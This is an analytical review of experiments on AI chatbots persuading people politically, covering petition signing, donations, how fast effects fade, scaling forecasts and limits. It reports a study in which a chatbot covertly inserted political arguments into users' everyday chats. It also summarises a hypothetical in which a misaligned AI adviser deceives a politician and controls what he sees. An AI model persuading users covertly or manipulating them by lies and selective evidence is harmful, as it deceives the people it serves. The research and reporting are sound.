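Nearly all the results on scale, post-training and prompting are based on the opinions people report a few minutes after a paid conversation. Forecasting political influence also requires knowing whether changes in opinion affect behaviour and how long they last. Suppose one model moves opinion by 12 points and another by 8. The difference between them matters much less if they produce the same number of votes or donations, or if both effects vanish within a month.

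Recent experiments show that AI conversations can get people to act. But the methods that change opinions most aren't clearly the ones that produce the most action, and most of the opinion change fades within months. One attempt at covert persuasion in everyday chatbot use had very little effect.

### Signing real petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Each participant rated a real petition, such as one to stop the risk of nuclear war or one to end suffering for mother pigs. The treatment group then talked for about seven minutes with a commercial model that tried to get them to sign it, while a control group chatted about a topic such as recycling. Afterwards, everyone could sign by entering a name and email address and agreeing to receive emails from the organisation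 behind the petition. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

| | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 8,000 | 9,950 |
| Effect on signing | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Effect on directing charity money to the petition's organisation | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |

In the first experiment, people also gave the organisation 8p more of their own bonus. They made slightly more clicks in a dull task that raised money for it, but that result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

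These are large effects for a short conversation. But the experiments had no comparison group that read a short static appeal, so they don't show how many people would have signed after reading one.

The researchers then checked whether the conditions that most increased support for a petition also produced the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 conditions (five models, each with three kinds of prompt), and the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05. The second had eight conditions, one for each persuasion strategy, and the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation was significantly different from zero.

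With so few conditions, a real link could easily be missed. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first correlation and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. Each condition in the first experiment also had only roughly 430 people, so chance alone could move its signing rate by up to 5 points.

Other results make a strong link less likely. Conditions in which people said they had learned more also raised support more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85, but the correlations between reported learning and the effect on signing were −0.15 and −0.16. In the second experiment, the strategies' effects on signing differed by more than chance would explain, so noise probably didn't hide a relationship as strong as the one between learning and support.

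The information prompt, which had changed opinions most in the *Science* experiments, increased signing the least of the eight strategies (+16.2 pp). Helping people plan when and how to act added 21.2 pp, and letting the model combine all the strategies added 23.7 pp. In the first experiment, the information prompt raised support nearly three times as much as prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200, but it did no better on signing (+12 pp compared with +13 pp). Giving people more facts may therefore explain much of the change in opinion but not why they act.

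### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

Support rose mostly among people who hadn't already supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who had. This fits the distinction political scientists draw between persuasion and mobilisation. An opponent who moves from 2 to 4 on a seven-point scale has changed a lot but probably still won't sign. Someone who starts at 6 may need only a reminder and a link to sign. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a lack of room for supporters' opinions to rise didn't account for the pattern.

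A campaign that chose its model using the usual opinion experiments would therefore get the one best at winning over the unconvinced, which might not be the best at getting its own supporters to vote.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) also found that changes in belief did not always carry over to actions. Its models could talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them, but when participants wrote mock social media posts afterwards, arguments against a theory had a large effect on what they wrote and arguments for it had little. People may hesitate to repeat a doubtful claim in public even when they have started to believe it. The posts were only an exercise, so real sharing could differ.

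Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested both beliefs and actions in nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. After talking with Gemini 3 Pro, participants could make commitments, including one involving money. The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, but the results varied between countries and topics, and the model wasn't consistently more successful when it used manipulative tactics more often.

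### Raising money against professional canvassers

In the last of their contests with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations instead of opinions. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British firm that raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked by text with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. A control group talked about something non-political.

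The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 percentage points of the bonus (95% interval 1.5 to 11.6), or nearly 7p a person. Claude raised them by 21.3 points (16.6 to 26.0), which was 14.7 points (11.3 to 18.1) more than the canvassers did. More people donated after talking with Claude, and those who donated gave more.

The paper's abstract describes the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is much less certain than the 14.7 pp lead, because both effects depend on a control group of only 341 people. With the same lead, Claude would be a little over twice as effective if the canvassers' true effect were 11.6 pp, and more than ten times as effective if it were 1.5 pp.

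Because of its earlier petition research, the team instructed Claude to explain what an individual donation achieves. So facts may still help to produce action when they concern the action itself rather than the wider issue. But the donation experiment didn't compare this prompt with any other. The canvassers also had to type rather than speak, and the money came from a small bonus rather than anyone's household budget.

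Models can also raise money without a conversation. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals written by language models raised at least as much money as appeals written by people.

### How quickly do the effects fade?

In the first of the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again a month later. Among people who had talked with GPT-4o and answered both times, 36% of the immediate effect remained for the first conversation and 42% for the second.

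The contests with human experts had a much longer follow-up. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 people from the first three experiments, about two-thirds of the original participants, rated the same issues again.

| Persuader | Immediate effect (pp) | Effect after 5–10 months (pp) | 95% interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

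At the follow-up, the models were still more persuasive than the humans, but their lead had shrunk to 1.5 pp (0.5 to 2.4). The models kept about 14% of their original effect and the humans about 5%, though the intervals are too wide to show that AI persuasion lasts proportionally longer. The team had not preregistered the follow-up.

Opinion change seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If an effect shrank to 40% of its size each month, only about 1% would be left after five months (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01), but 14% remained. The comparison is rough because the two follow-ups involved different models and issues.

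Even a small lasting effect helps answer the objection that participants in these experiments merely tell researchers what they seem to want to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people would have little reason to keep doing this for months. The team also thought the effects of the AI's long, rapid messages might fade faster than those of human messages, but found no sign of this.

Smaller studies have found effects that last for weeks. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations designed to weaken people's views reduced their confidence for up to 21 days, while conversations designed to strengthen them had no comparable effect. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), shifts in moral judgment were still present after two weeks, but only about 50 people took part.

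About four and a half months after the donation experiment, its participants received another £1 bonus and could again give some of it to Save the Children. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The first donations still counted, as a vote or signature would, so a persuader who reaches people just before they act may not need the effect to last.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

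All these experiments set up a conversation in which an AI tries to persuade the participant. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and it occasionally slips in a political argument.

The team built a chatbot service with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

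- **Covert persuasion (1,422 people).** For eight weeks, the chatbot argued against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally.
- **One open conversation (632 people).** They used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation in the final survey with a chatbot that openly challenged their view.
- **Control (1,106 people).** They used the ordinary chatbot, then had a conversation about autumn.

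Under the covert instruction, the chatbot was to raise basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if there was a good opening. Velez and colleagues chose the topic because few people have firm views on it and it can come up in conversations about jobs, money or automation.

| Outcome | Covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
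| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for or against $1,500 a month | 1 pp (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 pp (16.9 to 24.9) |

The last row treats the question about monthly payments as a yes-or-no vote, a choice the team made after collecting the data. On that measure, the covert effect can't be distinguished from zero. On the more precise three-question scale, it is barely significant in the team's planned one-sided test.

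This is partly because many people never encountered the argument. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The team then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end of the study.

But limited exposure explains only part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect on the people it reached:

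0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Hearing the argument more often didn't seem to make it more persuasive. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

The covert arguments were also much shorter. The sentences that named basic income totalled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People gave their opinions right after the open conversation, while a covert argument could be weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for the argument in the 24 hours before the survey, the covert effect was 0.10 standard deviations. This suggests that the effect fades and that this explains some of the gap, although people who talk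 about money the day before a survey may differ from those who don't.

The covert group was slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Their actual use didn't fall detectably during the experiment.

A company might persuade people more effectively than this experiment did. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions. They didn't use persuasion post-training or slanted search results, and a company could make its chatbot argue more forcefully, at a greater risk of discovery. But the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and steered them towards economics, so ordinary users would probably encounter the argument less often. The experiment also covered only one issue.

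### Getting people to listen

The open conversation had an effect of 21 pp, close to the 20 pp average for commercial models on college tuition in the US survey experiments described earlier. Paid surveys therefore seem to measure how persuasive a conversation is reasonably well, but they can't measure how often people would have such conversations without being paid.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps: people must receive a message and then accept it. Survey experiments ensure the first step by paying people to talk to a chatbot.

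People rarely bring up politics with chatbots on their own. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. About 0.5% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 included a request for a voting recommendation. A broader category that included public policy and social issues made up nearly 6%. People who do raise politics are also likely to be the most politically engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

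Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise argues that persuasive ability may be hard to turn into real influence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further, saying that study results have not translated into real-world persuasion. There is little evidence that they have, but such evidence would be hard to get. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations. Without a randomly chosen control group, nobody can tell whether those conversations change a few votes in a hundred or none.

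### Do larger models have larger lasting effects?

No published study appears to have measured how effects on behaviour or lasting effects vary with model scale. The one-month result in the *Science* experiments is for GPT-4o alone, and the donation experiment used only Claude Opus 4.6. The petition experiments used several commercial models, but comparing these models can't isolate the effect of scale.

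The two petition experiments allow a rough comparison over time because both used the same information prompt. The prompt's effect on signing rose from about 12 percentage points in September 2025 to 16.2 in March 2026, when newer Claude and Gemini models had replaced the older ones. But two of the eight petitions had also changed, and the difference between the two effects has a margin of error of up to 5 points.

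*Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset of conversations in which people talked once a week for four weeks with one of four randomly assigned models. This design could show whether some models have more lasting effects than others, but the four models came from different companies, so it couldn't separate the effects of size and post-training.

The covert experiment can't show whether a more persuasive model would have done better, because participants chose between DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. In a separate paid survey that randomly assigned participants to one of the two models, both were highly persuasive in open conversation, and Claude's lead was about as large as its margin of error.

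Differences between models also become harder to detect as the effects fade. The fitted line for chat-tuned models rises by 1.83 pp per tenfold increase in compute. The table shows how much of that rise would remain if every model kept the same share of its effect, 39% after one month and 14% after ten. It also shows roughly how many people would need to talk with each of two models for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if individual results have a standard deviation of 15 points.

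| When people give their opinion | Gap between models 10 times apart in compute (pp) | People per model | Gap between models 5,000 times apart (pp) | People per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1.83 | 1,050 | 6.8 | 80 |
| After 1 month | 0.7 | 7,000 | 2.7 | 500 |
| After 10 months | 0.26 | 50,000 | 0.95 | 4,000 |

After ten months, a study would need an impractically large sample to detect a difference between two similar models, but not between a very small model and a very large one. The table assumes that all models keep the same share of their initial effect, which is untested. The gap would shrink more slowly than the table suggests if larger models' arguments are easier to remember, and faster if their extra effect comes from presenting many facts that people soon forget.

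## What do the results imply for forecasts?

If training compute keeps growing at its recent rate, scale alone should make the best models about 1 percentage point more persuasive each year. A single change in post-training can increase persuasiveness by nearly as much as three years of that growth. Nobody knows how close models already are to the limit of how much a conversation can persuade, so extrapolating from model size gives only a starting point for a forecast.

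### From compute to points per year

The line through all 17 models in the *Science* experiments gives this forecast:

gain in pp = 1.59 × log₁₀(new compute ÷ old compute)

Ten times the compute would add 1.59 pp, and a hundred times would add 3.18 pp. (Hackenburg and colleagues give 3.19, probably because they used the unrounded slope.)

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold about every 17 months. The base-10 logarithm of 5 is 0.70, so the gain is 1.59 × 0.70 = 1.1 pp a year. The table shows the same calculation for the slopes of the chat-tuned and the commercial models, with 95% intervals in brackets.

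| Slope used | Gain per tenfold increase (pp) | Gain per year (pp) | Gain after three years (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 models | 1.59 | 1.1 (0.7 to 1.5) | 3.3 (2.2 to 4.5) |
| 10 chat-tuned models | 1.83 | 1.3 (1.0 to 1.6) | 3.8 (3.0 to 4.7) |
| 7 developer post-trained models | 0.32 | 0.2 (−0.8 to 1.3) | 0.7 (−2.5 to 3.9) |

The models had an effect of about 14 percentage points in the first two contests with human experts. With three more years of growth, the effect would be about 17 points on the first slope and between 11 and 18 points on the third.

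The chat-tuned slope is the best measure of how scale affects persuasiveness, but a forecast has to extend it far beyond the data. If compute grew fivefold each year from Grok-3, the largest model in the experiments, it would reach about 1,600 times that of the largest chat-tuned model after three years. The developer slope comes from the kind of model people use, but it is too imprecise to rule out either no growth in persuasiveness or fairly steady growth.

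The growth rate of compute matters less. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold a year, which puts the first forecast between 1.0 and 1.2 pp a year. Growth could also slow down. According to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*, training runs for frontier models have become about 1.4 times as long each year, and around 2027 they will reach about nine months, beyond which longer runs stop making economic sense. If runs stopped getting longer and companies didn't make up the difference with more chips, compute would grow 5 ÷ 1.4 = 3.6 times a year and persuasiveness by 0.9 pp a year. The slopes also apply only to pretraining compute, which will grow more slowly than total compute if a growing share goes to post-training.

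Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If persuasiveness grows by 1.1 percentage points a year, training costs roughly triple for each percentage point gained.

The intervals in the table describe the average line, and individual models can be far from it. Study 3 of the *Science* experiments compared four commercial models directly. The next table shows the predicted and measured leads of three of them over the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, with predictions based on estimated compute.

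| Model | Compute relative to GPT-4o (August 2024) | Predicted lead (pp) | Measured lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 12 times | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 times | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | Same (assumed) | 0 | 3.1 |

The formula puts the three models in exactly the wrong order. This should have been an easy test, because the researchers used these models to fit the line.

### Three possible futures

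Persuasiveness could keep rising by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute, level off, or move in irregular jumps as companies change their post-training.

| Future | Ten times the compute, same post-training | Same compute, new post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Steady gains | +1.6 to 1.8 pp | Little change |
| Approach to a ceiling | Close to 0 | Little change for the best models |
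| Irregular jumps | A gain too small to predict which model wins | Anything from a loss to a gain of 3 pp or more |

The results for chat-tuned models fit a forecast of steady gains in persuasiveness well. Gains were slower among the larger of these models, at about 1.4 pp per tenfold increase in scale, but that rate would still add 1 pp a year. The contests with human experts showed no clear rise between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, but this isn't evidence against steady growth, which would have added only about 0.5 pp in that half-year.

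The best evidence for a ceiling comes from static messages, where an S-shaped curve fitted slightly better than a line without a limit. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ceiling at about 12 percentage points (pp) in their 2024 preprint. In conversation, GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o both passed 15 pp when told to use facts and evidence. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the conversations were with British rather than American participants and covered different issues. Still, a limit for 200-word messages may not apply to longer exchanges.

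The contests with human experts also suggest that the limit on persuasion depends on the format. The slowed-down AI and the coached debaters both moved people about 10 pp, which may be the limit for short, slow messages. Without the restriction, the AI moved people about 4 pp further, so the limit for fast, long messages must be higher.

A forecast of irregular jumps fits the commercial models best. The two versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness by more than 3 percentage points, and the larger GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 were both less persuasive than the newer version. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that advances in persuasiveness at the frontier are more likely to come from new post-training than from scale. The UK AI Security Institute expects the same, although it warns that its report is not a forecast.

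The argument compares the largest gain from post-training with the average gain from scale, which isn't quite fair because the largest of several gains is usually bigger than a typical one and partly due to luck. The reward model, for example, added only 0.6 pp to commercial models. A typical post-training update could increase persuasiveness by less than a year's growth in compute does, or make a model less persuasive. Post-training could also improve regularly enough to produce a smooth trend, but nobody has tested enough successive versions of one model to find out.

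A mixture of the three fits the evidence better than any one alone. Scale slowly raises the general level of persuasiveness, and post-training puts individual models a few points above or below it. Persuasiveness presumably has a limit above current levels.

### How far can people be persuaded?

To find out what their methods could achieve together, Hackenburg and colleagues used machine learning to identify the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt, personalization and post-training in the *Science* experiments. Picking the combination with the highest score would exaggerate its effect, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck. To avoid this, they used cross-fitting, choosing the combinations with one part of the data and measuring their effect with another.

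| Participants | Average combination (pp) | Most persuasive combinations (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| People who initially disagreed | 15.2 | 26.5 |

On the trend line for all 17 models, raising the effect from 9.4 to 15.9 pp through scale alone would take about 12,000 times the compute, or nearly six years of compute growth. Part of this gap is itself due to scale, because the average includes some very small models. Someone who wants a more persuasive chatbot can still gain far more by choosing well among existing models and prompts than by waiting for next year's models.

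The 15.9 pp is the best result one team got from the methods it had tried by May 2025, and some of those methods were deliberately limited, so it isn't a ceiling. It's only slightly higher than the 15.5 pp that GPT-4.5 reached with the information prompt, so the other methods added little to a good model with a good prompt. That could mean the combinations were approaching a limit, or just that most of those methods have small effects.

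There are good reasons to expect some limit on AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues point to influential theories of communication that predict hard psychological limits on persuasion. People have values and loyalties that a statistic can't change, and they stop paying attention. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, October 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen said he worries less about AI persuasion because, as a professor, he finds people "pretty hard to persuade". But no experiment has located the limit, and an effect of 26.5 pp on opponents after a short chat suggests that it isn't very low.

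The opinion scale can also make persuasiveness appear to reach a limit. Suppose that average support for a policy is 40 out of 100, and that each new generation of models closes a quarter of the remaining distance to 100. The first generation raises support to 55, the second to about 66 and the third to about 75. The gains shrink from 15 points to about 11 and then about 8, so a graph would show persuasiveness levelling off, even though each generation closed the same share of the remaining distance.

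Limited room for opinions to move may already affect the results. In the first two contests with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead was 8.7 percentage points at the 25th percentile of starting opinion, but 3.7 at the 75th. They note that people who already agreed had less room to move. Results for opponents alone are more informative about a real limit. Among people who started out opposed, 48% supported the position after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the various human groups. About half of the opponents still did not support the position after talking with the AI, which leaves plenty of room for a better persuader if those people can be persuaded at all.

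Even if one conversation can change a person's opinion only so much, several conversations might change it more. Hackenburg and colleagues say future research should test whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the change in opinion.

### Why the results don't form a trend line

Plotting each experiment's effect against its date would give a misleading trend. The information-prompted GPT-4.5 had an effect of 15.5 pp in spring 2025, the four models in the US tuition experiment averaged 20.3 pp that August, and the models in the contests with human experts had an effect of about 14 pp that autumn. The graph would show AI becoming much more persuasive over the summer and then losing all of the gain within months.

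The change was mostly in the measurement, because the US figure counts people while the British figures are points on a scale. The issues also differed, and the elite debaters in the contests had chosen the ones they expected to argue best.

The choice of audience can change the measured persuasive effect more than years of progress do. In the *Science* experiments, counting only people who initially disagreed raised the average effect from 9.4 to 15.2 pp, with the same models and conversations. That 5.8 pp difference is about as large as the gain from five years of growth in compute.

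### How many people would a test need?

Even a perfectly matched experiment needs many people to detect the gain from ten times the compute. A standard formula gives the number for each of two models:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. SD is the standard deviation of individual results after adjusting for people's starting opinions. With an illustrative SD of 20 points and a difference of 1.6 pp:

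n = 2 × 7.84 × 400 ÷ 2.56 = 2,450 people per model

| Difference to detect | Size (pp) | People per model (SD 20, illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions of GPT-4o | 3.1 | 650 |
| Ten times the compute, all 17 models | 1.6 | 2,450 |
| One year of growth in compute | 1.1 | 5,200 |
| Ten times the compute, developer slope | 0.32 | 61,000 |

If the SD is 15, the 2,450 falls to about 1,400. If the outcome is a yes-or-no answer and about half of people say yes, the SD is about 50 and the number rises to about 15,000.

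Such tests are affordable. Participants in the contests with human experts earned about £12 an hour. At that rate, if each session takes 20 minutes, paying 2,450 people for each of two models would cost about £20,000 before the recruitment site's fees. Detecting a jump like GPT-4o's would cost about £5,000.

### When to retest, and who benefits

Companies should retest persuasiveness after every major change in post-training, because the largest known jump between commercial models came from an update that did not change the model's name or, as far as outsiders know, its compute. If persuasiveness rose steadily with scale, testing frontier models about every 17 months would be enough to catch each gain of 1.6 pp. If it were near a ceiling, tests could be even less frequent.

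The results of these tests also depend on the prompt. In Study 3, GPT-4.5 was 5.1 pp more persuasive than the older GPT-4o when both used the information prompt, but only 2.0 pp more persuasive with the other prompts. A test that used only an ordinary prompt could miss most of the persuasiveness a determined user would gain from a new model.

Training compute alone is a poor warning sign. A rule that required persuasion tests only above a certain amount of compute would treat the two versions of GPT-4o alike. It could also miss the small Llama model, which was about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o once a reward model chose its replies. Compute is more useful for identifying the very smallest models, which a regulator could reasonably ignore. The one with half a billion parameters hardly persuaded anyone.

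Steady gains from scale would favour the companies with the most compute, but perhaps not by much. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in general ability. If the same gap applies to persuasion, a gain of 1.1 pp a year would put closed models only 0.4 to 0.7 pp ahead. If persuasiveness is near a ceiling, that lead would disappear as open models caught up.

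If post-training matters most, whoever has the right methods and data has the advantage. The reward model in the *Science* experiments needed tens of thousands of conversations, each with a record of how far the person's opinion had moved. Hackenburg and colleagues have kept most transcripts from the contests private, partly because people could use such records to train persuasive models. A company that runs a popular chatbot could collect far more of these records than any research team.

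Equal access to persuasive AI wouldn't necessarily make influence equal. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides in a campaign depend on the same few companies, those companies can influence the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for. But cheap persuasive AI could also help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents.

For mass persuasion, reach may matter more than any of these differences. Adding 1.6 percentage points to an effect of 14 points makes each conversation about 11% more effective. A campaign would get the same total change in opinion by using the older model to hold about 11% more conversations.

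### Was Sam Altman right?

On 25 October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman predicted in a post that AI would become "capable of superhuman persuasion well before" it surpassed people in general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* includes the post. Fox News noted at the time that Altman didn't elaborate.

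The first part of the forecast has come true for typed conversations with strangers. In the first two contests with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI's. (Debaters who returned after coaching count twice.) The highest was 9.9 percentage points, for a coached debater, which was 4 points below the AI's. Clark used "superpersuasion" in the headline of his report on the results.

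The predicted order was right too, since AI became more persuasive than these experts while people were still better at many other things. Whether this happened "well before" superhuman general intelligence depends on when that arrives. Persuasion wasn't far ahead of every other ability, though. By the time AI beat the debaters, Chen and colleagues could already describe language models as increasingly superhuman at mathematics and coding.

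Altman's wording suggests something stronger than a lead of 4 to 6 percentage points over experts, most of which fades within months. The AI is also superhuman mainly in how much it can say in a given time. That advantage still matters outside experiments, where nobody will slow the AI down.

### What forecasters expected

There appear to be no published expert or market forecasts of persuasive effects in percentage points. The closest are forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings. The company had rated its o1-preview model a Medium persuasion risk, on a scale from Low to Critical. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 respondents that included a question on whether these ratings would rise by the end of 2025.

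Metaculus, a public forecasting site, ran the same question. In *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), 11 forecasters gave a 52% chance that OpenAI would report a persuasion risk of High or above by the end of 2025. In February 2025, ten forecasters from a Harvard student group put the chance at 41%, and another snapshot of the question shows 15%.

These are small groups, and the question was partly about OpenAI's procedures. In April 2025, the company removed persuasion from the risks it formally tracks, so a low forecast after that date would be weak evidence of how persuasive anyone expected AI to become.

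### The case for much larger gains

Scale alone can't justify a forecast that AI will soon be dramatically more persuasive. If the trend across all 17 models continues, doubling the 14-percentage-point effect would take about 500 million times as much compute, or more than 12 years at the current rate of compute growth.

Reinforcement learning on real people's changes of opinion might make models more persuasive, but no published experiment appears to have tried it for political persuasion. Models improved quickly at mathematics and coding once developers could train them directly on success. Persuasion is harder to train this way because the signal from each conversation is noisy and people can't be tested millions of times a day. A company with hundreds of millions of users could overcome much of that noise.

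A second argument is that the experiments leave out the most powerful means of persuasion. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical politician whose AI adviser has been right many times, including about an infrastructure bill that the politician wrongly ignored. The AI then claims that a trusted human adviser is disloyal. A think-tank report and messages from voters seem to confirm this, but AI has shaped both. When the politician asks for the case against the claim, the AI gives only the weakest arguments.

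In this story, the AI's influence comes from its record of good advice and its control over what the politician sees, so no single message has to be especially persuasive. Anyone who stops listening to their AI is at a disadvantage against rivals who trust theirs. The AI only needs to make a surprising but plausible lie believable, and the essay doesn't suggest that it could convince people of anything, such as that 1 + 1 = 3.

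One commenter replied that politicians already have expert advisers with their own biases, and that these advisers have influence without being "extremely persuasive". The commenter thought the real danger was that people would defer to AI because it was competent, and that "persuasion" was the wrong word for this. The essay's author answered that politicians with human advisers still do most of the important thinking themselves, but might not if AI advised them, summarized their documents and filtered their news.

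The disagreement is partly about what counts as persuasion. A comment on the forum post *My brush with superhuman persuasion* counts bribery and blackmail as the most effective forms of persuasion. Forecasts of "superhuman persuasion" can therefore be about different things, and the experiments measure only the effects of arguments.

In the 2025 interview on Conversations with Tyler, Altman said that if much of the world talks to one model that keeps learning from those conversations, it might gradually convince people of something without anyone intending it. Even a tiny effect could matter if it pushed hundreds of millions of people in the same direction.

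The eight-week covert experiment by Velez and colleagues is the closest test of such quiet influence, and the effect was very small. That counts against the idea that everyday use makes people easy to persuade. But the chatbot in the experiment didn't control what else people read, and it hadn't spent years giving them good advice.

To test the role of trust more directly, researchers could randomly assign people to use either an assistant that gives reliably good advice or one that is right less often. After several months, both assistants would make the same argument about a political issue. If the more reliable assistant is much more persuasive, experiments in which people talk to an unfamiliar AI will have underestimated how persuasive a long-used assistant can be.
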